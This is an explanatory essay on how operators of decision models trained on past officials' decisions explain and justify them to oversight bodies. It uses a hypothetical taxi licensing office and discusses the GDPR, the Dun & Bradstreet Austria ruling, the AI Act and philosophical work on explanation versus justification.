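# Explaining automated decisions to oversight bodies when the model was trained on past human decisions

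## Models trained on past human decisions, and who questions them

A decision model is a computer model, fitted to data, whose output decides a case about a person or heavily influences the decision. Some decision models learn from what later happened to people, such as who repaid a loan. Others learn from what officials, underwriters or examiners decided in earlier cases, so they predict what a human decision-maker would have decided. When a court, a regulator or another outside body asks the operator to account for a decision, the operator can produce logs, records of the data, computed explanations, and figures showing that the model's outputs match past practice. Some of this material concerns how the model produced the output and some concerns whether the output is right, and the two are easy to confuse.

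Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), has used models trained on past human decisions since 2018. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, a tool can scan many previously reviewed applications to determine how likely an officer would be to approve a similar file. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists nine tools that approve all or part of an application automatically. Four combine rules that officers wrote with rules learned from data, and the other five use only officers' rules. A Government of Canada impact assessment describes another model, meant to predict the result of recalculating an employment insurance claim.

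Life insurers had the idea of modeling human decisions earlier. *Predictive Modeling for Life Insurance* (Stehno and Guszcza, 2018), a reprint of a 2010 paper from the consultancy Deloitte, explains how to build a model trained to predict the underwriter's decision. Munich Re's *The Impact on Relative Mortality and Prevalence From Triage* notes that some insurers still calibrate the models that sort their applicants to mimic their traditional underwriting.

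### From past files to a decision

To prepare the training data, a developer turns each past case into features, a fixed list of values such as age, years of experience or number of complaints. The developer then attaches the official's recorded decision, called the label. Case $i$ becomes a pair $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ holds the features and $y_i$ is 1 if the official said yes and 0 if the official said no.

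The model itself is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Stehno and Guszcza give about the simplest version, in which the developer multiplies each variable by its own weight and adds up the results. Put a past case into the formula and out comes a score, $r(x_i)$. Training is the search for parameter values that bring the scores close to the labels. One common way to measure closeness, which the textbook chapter *Classification* uses as its example, is the sum of squared differences over all $n$ past cases:

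$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(r(x_i)-y_i\right)^2$$

If the official said yes, a score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and a score of 0.2 adds 0.64. The training program changes the parameters, checks whether the sum has fallen, and repeats. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on artificial intelligence in judicial decisions, simplifies this to fitting many versions of the formula and keeping the one with the least prediction error. A neural network has far more parameters than a weighted sum, but training it has the same aim.

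The loop does not include the statute or policy that the officials were supposed to apply. The sum gets smaller only when the scores move towards what the officials recorded.

With unlimited data, the best possible score for a set of features would be the share of past cases with those features in which the official said yes. *Classification* compares this ideal to a lookup table. Real data never fill the table. Twenty yes-or-no features allow 1,048,576 combinations, so an office with tens of thousands of old files will have no exact match for most new applicants. The model has to estimate their scores from patterns in other people's cases.

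To turn a score into a decision, the operator needs a threshold above which the answer is yes. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a threshold of one half minimises mistakes. Suppose a wrong yes, meaning only a yes where the official would have said no, carries a loss of $a$, and a wrong no carries a loss of $b$. At score $r$, saying yes has an expected loss of $(1-r)a$ and saying no has an expected loss of $rb$, so yes is the better answer when $r > a/(a+b)$. An operator who thinks a wrong yes is three times as bad as a wrong no should therefore set the threshold at 0.75. The training data do not supply $a$ and $b$, so somebody has to choose them.

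Finally, the developer tests the model on cases that were not used to build it. Stehno and Guszcza split their data into three roughly equal parts: one to fit the model, one to adjust it so that it does not reproduce quirks of the first, and one set aside until the end. The agreement rate is the share of cases in this third part where the model gives the same decision as the human did.

Past decisions can also influence a language model that was not trained on them, if it receives a few similar past cases and their outcomes along with the new request. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested seven language models, and four of them shifted their decisions towards the recorded outcomes. A warning that past decisions might contain recording errors, and that the written criteria determine the decision, reduced the shift from 39 percentage points to about 22. For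 one DeepSeek model, agreement with the human answer rose by 20.5 points when the outcomes of three past cases matched that answer, and fell by 18.6 points when they contradicted it.

### Predicting the official or predicting the outcome

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of the same textbook, distinguishes three kinds of automation. An agency may write its existing rules into software. It may use machine learning to reproduce informal human judgment, as when a school trains a program to grade essays as teachers would. Or it may use machine learning to predict an outcome it cares about, as when a lender predicts repayment from earlier borrowers' histories.

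The essay grader and the lender can run identical code and differ only in their training labels, but the labels change what an error means. If a repayment model is wrong about a borrower who got the loan, the borrower's later payments show it. A model of officials' decisions counts as wrong when an official decided otherwise, even though the official may have been the one who was mistaken.

*Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (2020) tested how well a model trained on historical screening decisions predicted a downstream outcome, whether services were offered. The model's mean squared error was 0.3207 (95% confidence interval 0.3143 to 0.3271), significantly worse than that of models trained on the downstream outcome, even though it could use inputs that were unavailable to the others at prediction time. The researchers did not find this surprising. The model had never been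 trained to predict whether services were offered.

Organisations train models on past decisions mostly because those are the data they have. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes the usual situation as one expert decision per case and no ground truth. Outcomes may take decades to appear, or never appear. Stehno and Guszcza expected insurers to move on to modelling mortality itself once they had found the data. Training on decisions can also reduce inconsistency, which is a better argument for it than convenience. Teachers grade unevenly, for example, and *When is automated decision making legitimate?* grants that a model fitted to many of their grades can smooth out some of the unevenness.

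The two targets are not always easy to separate. Police forces often use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, but an arrest is itself an officer's decision. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) deals with this by using separate symbols for the human decision, the recorded outcome, and the outcome the organisation cares about.

### The licensing office

The later arguments use an invented example of a city office that licenses taxi drivers. The office has 50,000 past decisions by its officers, each a grant or a refusal. A developer trains a decision model on 40,000 of them and tests it on the other 10,000, with the threshold at 0.5. The model's decision matches the officers' in 9,300 of the test cases, an agreement rate of 93%, and differs in 700. The office puts the model into service. A new applicant scores 0.41, the office refuses the licence without any officer looking at the file, and the applicant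 complains to an oversight body.

The Canadian tools, by contrast, cannot refuse an application or recommend a refusal, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a ministerial briefing, and the department trains its officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. Stehno and Guszcza describe a similar limit in insurance, where the model could excuse an applicant from further medical tests but could not lower the offer. The licensing office has dropped that protection. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), a British consultation draft, distinguishes between decisions that follow from a model's output with no human involved and decisions in which a person weighs the output alongside other information. The taxi refusal is fully automated, so no officer can be called to give reasons for it.

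### Who can ask, and with what powers

The applicant alone may not get far. IRCC, for one, keeps the rules in its tools internal, to prevent fraud. An oversight body, meaning a court, regulator, data protection authority, ombudsman or auditor outside the organisation that runs the model, can usually get further. How far depends on the country and the statute, but the common pattern looks roughly like this:

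| Body | Documents | Data | Access to the system | Power over the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Can order disclosure | Can order disclosure if relevant to the dispute | Unusual; often through an expert | Can annul an unlawful decision |
| Sector regulator | Can require them from those it supervises | Often | Sometimes | Can order changes or impose penalties; seldom reopens single cases |
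| Data protection authority | Can require them | Yes, for personal data | Often | Can fine, or order the processing to stop |
| Ombudsman | Usually, from public bodies | Varies | Varies | Recommends; does not annul |
| External auditor | As the mandate allows | As the mandate allows | As the mandate allows | Reports findings only |

Two cases from October 2026 show ombudsmen recommending changes and leaving public bodies to make them. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the government had administered its aged-care assessment system unreasonably, because assessors could not change an automated result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. The Ombudsman urged the government to let humans override these results. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the government expects to open a review route for exceptional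 circumstances in January 2027. In Brussels, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission to keep better records of how outside experts use AI when they evaluate projects for EU funds, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use* (2026).

Data protection authorities can impose fines. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people made without meaningful human involvement, and *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links it to an €825 million fine on Uber.

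Insurance regulators in the United States work largely by requesting information. The NAIC (2024), the association of state insurance commissioners, suggests in its guidance that states ask life insurers about the source data for their underwriting models, even when a third party supplied the data or the score, and about the insurers' own audits of data sets and models. One of the association's committees adopted the guidance on 14 August 2024, according to NAIC's *Accelerated Underwriting*.

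### Four questions about one refusal

Any body that takes up the taxi driver's complaint may want to know what happened in this case, where the model came from, why the model gave this output, and whether the output is right. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), instead lists six types of explanation (rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact) and splits each into a part about process and a part about the individual outcome. Most of the information it covers fits under one of the four questions.

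When asked what happened in a case, the office provides its audit trail. This is a time-ordered record of the applicant's details that went into the model, the model version, the score it produced, the threshold, and any intervention by an officer.

The office has to consult the 40,000 files to show where the model came from. An oversight body may ask which officers decided them, in which years and under which version of the licensing rules, and what the developer discarded or corrected. The relevant evidence is data provenance, the record of where training data came from, who labelled it and how it was changed. The ICO guidance calls for much the same information under its data heading, including the sources, the quality checks, and how the developer divided the data between training and testing.

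It is harder to explain from records alone why the score was 0.41. IRCC describes its own rules as if-then logic that a reviewer can read, and an office with a model like that could point to the rule that applied. An office with a more complicated model will probably use a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after the score by a method separate from the model's own computation. Feature attribution, for instance, divides the score among features such as the driving record and the complaints. Training data attribution estimates how the score would change if some of the past cases were removed or weighted differently.

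The applicant's real grievance is that the refusal is wrong. The office's easiest reply is to cite the 93% and argue from past practice that its officers used to decide this way and the model decides as they did. The office could also offer evidence from outside the training data, such as a fresh decision by an officer who reads the whole file. IRCC does something similar with its approvals, sending a certain percentage of the automatically approved files for full human review, according to its *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) proposes a different check for models that learn from historical decisions about donor kidneys. An automated auditor compares each recommendation, and the rule behind it, with the published medical literature. It then provisionally keeps the recommendation,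 proposes considering the opposite, or asks for further review. For a taxi licence, the licensing rules would take the place of the medical literature.

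## Explaining a decision and justifying it

The taxi driver with the score of 0.41 can ask how the office got that number, or why refusing the licence is right. An explanation is an account of how an output came about, which here means how the model turned the driver's file into 0.41. A justification gives reasons why the output is right or lawful under the standard that governs the case, which here means showing that the licensing rules require or permit a refusal, given the file. An office can have either one without the other, because the explanation need not mention the rules and the justification need not mention the model.

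Suppose the office must refuse anyone with a current driving ban, may refuse someone after a serious complaint from a passenger, and has no other grounds for refusal. Suppose also that the model is a weighted sum that anyone can read. For one applicant, it starts from an average score of 0.62, subtracts 0.06 for a minor complaint and 0.15 for the applicant's home district, and arrives at 0.41. The office can explain this refusal completely but cannot justify it, because neither a minor complaint nor a home district is a ground for refusal.

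If the office replaced the weighted sum with a large neural network that nobody can read, and the applicant had a driving ban, nobody could explain the 0.41. The ban would still justify the refusal, because any officer who opened the file would have had to refuse. If the weighted sum had taken off most of its points for the ban, the office could both explain and justify the refusal. If the network gave 0.41 to someone with one minor complaint, the office could do neither. Its 93% agreement rate does not show how the network reached that score or which rule the applicant fails to meet.

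An oversight body that asked only for explanations would object to the network's correct refusal of the banned driver, but it might accept the readable model's refusal.

### Who has to accept the reasons

*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction. In its example, a bank tells an applicant that their income is too low to cover the loan instalments safely. That explains the refusal, but the applicant can still ask why the bank set the threshold at that income. The bank starts to justify the decision when it cites its credit policy, the regulatory guidelines behind the threshold, and the aim of not exposing people to debts they cannot afford.

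Where they differ is in what makes a justification succeed. For Tajouri and colleagues it has to offer reasons that the affected person can find reasonable. They take this from the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, who held that an argument succeeds by winning the reasoned agreement of its audience and that no argument is binding in itself. From the philosopher Jürgen Habermas they take several models of what makes an action rational: its fit with objective facts, its compliance with norms, its sincerity about values, or its ability to survive open discussion. This gives them four models, each of which can serve to explain or to justify. Applied to the taxi office, they might look like this:

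| Model | Used to explain | Used to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The home district lowered the score by 0.15 | The developer followed accepted statistical practice |
| Norm-oriented | The developer left out nationality because the law forbids its use | The refusal complies with the licensing rules |
| Expressive | The office automated because it wanted consistent decisions | The applicant cares about consistent treatment too |
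| Communicative | An officer answers questions until the applicant understands the process | An officer and the applicant argue until the applicant can accept the reasons, even without the licence |

A norm-oriented explanation must include the norms that shaped the system's design, but a norm-oriented justification can rest on a norm that nobody had in mind when building the system, provided the result complies with it.

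The paper's real-world example is admission to French universities. Since 2018, school leavers have applied through a national platform, Parcoursup, which matches applicants to courses. Universities set their own criteria, and some rank applicants by hand while others use local algorithms. Rejected applicants bring about 23,000 appeals a year to the regional authorities. A single department can receive another 500 to 1,000 requests, and universities often answer these with standard text.

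Tajouri and colleagues find that these answers mostly fail. The ministry offers technical help with the algorithm to people who want advice on where to apply. It points out that the platform is legal, which most rejected applicants do not dispute. They complain that a good student deserves a place on the course of their choice. Parents say that everyone hides behind the algorithm, and applicants rarely get to talk to anyone who took part in the decision.

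Master's degree admissions should worry an oversight body more. Tajouri and colleagues, citing a book about these appeals, report that the regulations prohibit selection by grades, but that the director of one law programme said grades are used in practice. The platform then records a rejected candidate's level as "satisfactory", when those admitted were "excellent". A candidate who reads this has little chance of learning why they were rejected.

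The case is good evidence that standard letters leave rejected people unconvinced. It is weaker evidence of how students in general see the system, since only 27% called the platform unfair in a 2019 survey that the paper cites. It also doesn't show that conversation would work better, because it includes no university that tried it on any scale.

Making acceptance the test also creates a problem. Tajouri and colleagues themselves describe a company that rejects job applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood and says it wants to support the local economy. Many people might accept that reason, even if the company's real aim is to keep out poorer or more ethnically diverse applicants. An oversight body needs to check more than whether the taxi driver found the letter reasonable, because a driver may reject a lawful refusal, such as one based on a ban, or accept an unlawful one. An earlier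 account by Hénin and Le Métayer, from which Tajouri and colleagues depart on this point, ties justification to an external reference such as a legal or ethical norm, which fits the work of courts and regulators better.

### Legal reasons and causes

If the standard is a legal one, perhaps the office can leave the model out of its answer. One view in administrative law is that an agency owes a citizen the legal reasons for its decision, and that the citizen does not also need an account of what caused it.

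Under Danish law, for example, a municipality must compensate a parent for lost earnings if the parent has to care at home for a child with a serious, chronic or long-term illness. Parent A applies, and the municipality refuses because the illness does not count as serious. A proper statement of reasons would name the disease, set out what makes an illness serious under the statute, perhaps with a list of diagnoses, and explain why this one does not meet the criteria. Parent A can then dispute the diagnosis or the reading of the statute, if necessary in court.

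Nobody would expect the municipality to describe the caseworker's neurons, upbringing or training. Such a description could be accurate and still not connect the child's illness to the statute. On this view, the same is true of a description of a model's weights. The agency remains responsible for the decision whatever tools it used, and it has to answer questions about the decision in ordinary language.

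In *Explanation and justification*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield makes a similar comparison with a loan officer in an MRI scanner. The scan might show that a certain brain region was instrumental in refusing a loan, but that is neither a good nor a bad reason for the refusal. Hadfield adds, as the neuron comparison does not, that causes matter when a rule about decisions makes them matter. A lender may refuse a loan because it looks unprofitable, but not because of the applicant's race, the applicant's failure to bribe the loan officer, or the output of a random number generator. Checking for any of these reasons requires knowing something about what caused the refusal.

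Does the legal view still hold if the reasons in the letter played no part in producing the output? In the readable model's example, if the complaint had been serious, the office would have been allowed to refuse the licence but not required to. The model would still subtract only 0.06 for the complaint. Suppose the office then writes to the applicant that it refused the licence because of the complaint. Without the complaint, the score rises to 0.47, which is still a refusal. With the complaint included but the home district removed, the score is 0.56, which is enough for a licence. The letter therefore gives a lawful ground for the refusal but a false account of why the office refused.

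This would hardly matter with a driving ban, because the rules would require refusal whatever the model computed. A serious complaint leaves the office a choice, so somebody had to weigh it against the rest of the driver's record, and nobody did. The letter therefore reports a judgment that was never made, when the refusal actually rested on an address that the office had no power to consider. It also misleads the applicant into spending the appeal arguing about the complaint.

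Defenders of the legal view can answer part of this. Danish law requires the stated grounds to be truthful. The systems they recommend also only draft decisions, which a senior official finishes and signs, whereas the taxi office has no such official. In one version, the "administrative Turing test", the official works from a human draft and a machine draft without knowing which is which. The official's involvement helps only if he or she weighs the complaint. The complaint then becomes a reason for the refusal, and the origin of the draft matters much less.

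The comparison with neurons is also at the wrong level of detail. An applicant who asks whether their home district changed the result is asking the equivalent of an ordinary question to an officer, "Would you have refused me if I lived across the river?" They do not want a list of the network's weights.

### Do people know their own reasons?

But the officer might sincerely give the wrong answer. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) use this possibility to argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A judge who has settled on a fair outcome may search the precedents until something supports it. Appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable, and an appeal often needs the court's permission.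 On this argument, if society tolerates all this from judges, it cannot demand to see a machine's inner workings.

Much of the psychological evidence goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People sometimes do not notice what influenced them, or notice it but not its effect. When asked for their reasons, they work out what would plausibly have caused their response and report that. In the best-known example, shoppers comparing identical stockings tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but did not mention position when they gave their reasons.

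Researchers still dispute how much this proves. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article on the stocking case, argues that the usual interpretations misidentify what introspection is meant to observe. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues called the 1977 paper's legacy mixed because it was perhaps the most cited article in recent consciousness studies, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work.

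Johansson and others tested this more directly in experiments on choice blindness. Participants looked at two photographs of faces and picked the more attractive one. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

Judging a face quickly is quite different from spending an afternoon on a licensing file, but some evidence comes from closer to official work. Zerilli and colleagues cite a review which found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly, despite the judges' experience. Studies of people describing their own thinking after a task have also found substantial forgetting or fabrication. These findings do not give an error rate for licensing officers, but they are reason enough to check an officer's later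 account of a decision against other evidence.

Three experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), the researchers attribute this to people's mistaken belief that they understand how other humans decide.

Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but they object to requiring the operator to disclose how the system works internally. They model explanations of machine decisions on the reasons people ordinarily give for their own. If Mary stayed in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, we can understand that without knowing her brain chemistry. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls describing behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires the intentional stance. He distinguishes it from the design stance, which describes how the parts of a thing work together,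 and the physical stance, which describes what it consists of. For a machine, the nearest equivalent of Mary's reason would be a list of the factors that counted and how heavily, or of what would have changed the result. For example, a car insurer could tell a customer that they would have qualified for the cheapest tier if they had done 10% or less of their driving at night.

They think the stakes of a decision should determine how much transparency people can demand, whoever or whatever makes it. The one exception is that if machines could be considerably more accurate and less discriminatory than people, regulators could reasonably hold machines to that higher level.

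### Replies to the double-standard objection

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that sometimes only the design explains what went wrong. Their example is the crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. A single faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the aircraft's stability system, and the system pushed the nose down. An investigator needs to know that the design relied so heavily on one sensor, and saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply would not tell them that. People can inspect and change a design far more easily than a brain, so they bear more responsibility for it. Zerilli and colleagues themselves value transparency where it is easy to provide, and with software it often is.

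Günther and Kasirzadeh also doubt that every model has anything like reasons to report. An image classifier may depend on an arithmetic combination of pixel values that corresponds to nothing in ordinary language. A simpler model may give an approximate account in familiar words, but nobody can check that the account matches the original. This is a bigger problem for medical imaging than for a licensing office, whose inputs already have names such as "complaints" and "home district", though a large network can still combine those inputs in ways that have no name.

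Hill replies differently in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, granting that machines may be as transparent as people but thinking that the comparison misses the danger. People are opaque in much the same ways as each other, and we have had a long time to learn what that opacity hides. AI systems differ in their data, goals and design, and they change quickly, so a model might discriminate in ways that no human official would have thought of. Hill gives no figures for how often this happens, so the argument is a reason to look inside models but not evidence of what one would find there. It applies to the taxi office, where inspectors know to check whether an officer dislikes a certain district but may not think to check whether a model has inferred that district from the applicants' choice of driving school.

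Another reply is that giving a reason affects what people do afterwards. An officer who writes "refused because of a serious complaint" is committed to treating the next driver with such a complaint the same way, and colleagues will object if that doesn't happen. Even invented reasons can have this effect. In later choice-blindness experiments, participants who saw the same faces again tended to choose the one they had originally rejected but then defended. Other participants defended a political opinion opposite to the one they had given. Their views shifted towards it, and the shift was still there a week later, especially among those who had argued for it.

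A program that generates explanations for a separate model does not influence that model's decisions in this way. It can cite the complaint in a thousand letters while the model keeps subtracting 0.15 for the home district. This is a real difference between the program and the officer, but no study has yet compared how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions. If the officer invented the reason, applying it consistently afterwards also does little for the first driver who was refused.

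The objection also weakens the office's own case when the model was trained on officers' decisions. If officers misreport their reasons, the reasons in the 50,000 old files are unreliable too, and the office cannot use them to defend the model. An oversight body can at least test the model by submitting the same file twice, changing only the district, and comparing the scores. This test would not work on an officer, who will remember the file.

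### Trusting a model nobody understands

The office might try to justify the model as a whole without explaining its individual outputs. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas look for the justification in the choices people made when they built the model. They argue that a description of a model's rules helps people judge it only when the rules make intuitive sense. Anyone can see why a model might take off points for complaints, but if it takes off points for applying in March, even a complete description may leave everyone unable to say whether the rule is sensible.

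Explaining why the rules are what they are requires looking at the process that produced them. At the taxi office, people decided to predict officers' decisions instead of accidents, to include the home district, and to set the threshold at 0.5. An oversight body can ask them for their reasons and question those reasons. Good answers would support using the model, but they would not show that this driver should not have a licence.

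Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if they cannot readily understand it. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it works. Understanding does not guarantee trust either. If a simple, open procedure for allocating donor organs also penalised patients who drive red sports cars, anyone who understood it would trust it less.

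Babic and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. John gives blood because he wants to know whether he has an infection, and donating is easier than going to his doctor for a test. This reason motivates him but does not justify the donation, because donating puts other people at risk and his doctor could have tested him. They hold that a justification needs only normative reasons, which people can supply without examining how the model works. Suppose an algorithm ranks 50 white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, above 50 Black patients in their twenties, all in good health, for a kidney transplant. Even without knowing how the algorithm produced this ranking, people can see that it is hard to defend.

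Babic and colleagues compare this with an American appeal court, which reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion and not what actually moved the judge. They add in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. They call such exceptions extreme, but the bribe matters for the same reason as the home district. The rules exclude both influences, and a well-written opinion would conceal either. In a model trained on past decisions, an excluded influence need not be rare, because one officer's habit can affect every later applicant's score. The appeal court also reviews an opinion written by the person who made the decision, whereas the taxi office would have to write one afterwards for a decision that no person made.

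The paracetamol comparison has another weakness. Doctors could not say how the drug worked, but they had evidence from clinical trials that it relieved patients' pain. The office's 93% figure measures how often the model agrees with its officers. To argue as the doctors do, the office would need evidence that the model grants licences to drivers who qualify under the rules and refuses those who do not.

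## What courts and regulators can require

The taxi office cannot choose whether to explain a refusal or justify it. In the European Union, people and authorities can demand specific things under the GDPR and the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. American lenders have to give reasons when they refuse credit. Courts in the United States and England are also wary of reasons that a public body thinks of only after someone challenges its decision. The leading cases are *Chenery* in the United States and *Ermakov* in England.

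| Rule | Who may ask | What they can get | Explanation or justification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The person concerned | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Explanation |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The person concerned | Human review and a chance to contest the decision | A route to justification |
| GDPR, Article 58 | Data protection authority | Personal data and any other information it needs | Either |
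| AI Act, Articles 10 to 12 | Supervising authorities | Documentation, data records, logs | Mostly explanation, of the system as a whole |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person concerned | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Explanation |
| Regulation B (US) | A refused credit applicant | The principal reasons | Explanation |
| *Chenery*, *Ermakov* | A court reviewing a public body | The grounds the body gave at the time | Justification, on those grounds |

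### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to face a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A taxi licence is not a contract, and an applicant who cannot work without one has little freedom to refuse consent. An oversight body in the EU could therefore start by asking which law lets the office refuse applicants without an officer's involvement.

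Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves a large gap. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that the article does not apply if a bank employee refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation and does more than rubber-stamp it. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. According to IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, the Court worried that otherwise the agency would not have to give people any information about the score, and the lender probably would not have any to give.

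### The Austrian credit score

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what information a person must be given about an automated decision in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) rated CK's finances as too weak.

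CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. D&B had already given CK a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that nobody could work out from this how D&B had arrived at the score.

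CK now had a final judgment but still no explanation. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that D&B had done enough, although D&B had disclosed nothing more. CK challenged the council before the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what D&B should disclose. The expert said D&B should give CK her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also said D&B should list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that she could check this information.

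The information D&B had sent CK suggested that her credit was very good, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. This discrepancy was a good reason to check D&B's account. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" has to include, and whether CK was entitled to enough of it to test whether that account was true.

Lawyers had disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that the regulation mentions one explicitly only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble. The Court read Article 15 in the light of that recital and found "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. Its main reason was that people have a right to contest an automated decision, and they cannot use that right properly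 if they do not understand what led to the decision.

The operator must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. An account of equal weights doesn't help CK if D&B calculated the score that counted against her in some other way. The Court said that D&B had to explain how it reached the actual assessment, and that CK was also entitled to an explanation of why that assessment differed from the result sent to her. This amounts to requiring faithfulness, the technical term for how closely an explanation matches what produced the output.

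The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. An operator cannot satisfy the duty by sending a complex formula, an algorithm or a detailed description of every step, and the complexity of the calculation does not excuse it from explaining. The taxi office could neither send its network's weights nor reply that the network is too complicated to explain. For a large model, a summary short enough for an applicant to follow may leave out much of what the model did, and the judgment does not settle how much simplification is acceptable.

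It does suggest that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for D&B to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is easy with the readable taxi model. The office could tell the applicant that removing the minor complaint would not have changed the refusal but removing the home district would have, so the applicant would know what to contest.

The office could also cite a less revealing change. If ten more years of driving experience would add 0.10 to the score, the office could truthfully write that the applicant would have succeeded with that extra experience, and never mention the district. An oversight body that receives such a statement should ask which other changes would have reversed the result.

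### Trade secrets and checking the answer

D&B's secrecy argument had support in Austrian law, which generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the competing interests must be weighed in each case. An operator that believes the requested information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

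This lets the oversight body see more than the applicant does. CK might receive a one-page explanation in plain language, while the authority or court sees the formula and the data behind it and can recalculate the score. Under Article 58, data protection authorities can in any case demand all the information they need for their work. The Court left it to the Austrian court to decide what CK should get, as its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains.

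D&B also did not have to show that CK was a bad credit risk. The GDPR entitles CK to an explanation so that she can argue that point herself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits the legal scholars Edwards and Veale with identifying a weakness that no statute removes: even an accurate account of which factors mattered is not a meaningful explanation if the person cannot use it to contest or correct anything.

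The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, but the amendments were still under negotiation in late July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

### Training data, documents and logs under the AI Act

CK's case concerned one person's data and one score. The AI Act has more specific duties that help an authority find out how a developer trained a model, but they apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. A system can qualify if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

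Article 10 covers training data. The provider, usually the developer, has to keep track of where the data came from and how people labelled and cleaned them. It must also state its assumptions about what the data are meant to measure, and examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

The requirement that training data be free of errors is hard to apply to a model trained on past decisions. If an officer wrongly refused a driver a licence in 2019 and the file records a refusal, the record is accurate. It is an error only if the label is supposed to show who qualified for a licence. Early in an audit, the auditor should therefore read the provider's stated assumption about what the labels measure.

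Under Article 11, the provider must draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The documentation covers the system's general logic, the main design choices, what the system is designed to optimise, the provenance of the training data, the labelling procedures and the test results. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, and both the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must keep the logs they control for at least six months. An ombudsman who receives a complaint a year after the decision may therefore find that the log of the case no longer exists, even though the model's documentation is complete.

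These duties help authorities more than applicants. Market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can see the documentation and the training data. Equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights can request the documentation through those authorities. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, set out this procedure and did not change those bodies' existing powers to question operators directly.

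The taxi office may not have to meet any of these requirements, because Annex III does not list taxi licences. The heading of its employment category mentions access to self-employment, but the uses under that heading concern recruiting and managing workers. The Omnibus's preamble also cites tools that assess applications for "public permits or licences" as an example of where bias can arise in systems that are not high-risk. This suggests that the legislators did not consider permit tools in general to be high-risk, though it does not settle the question for taxi licences. The GDPR would still apply to the office.

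### The right to an explanation in Article 86

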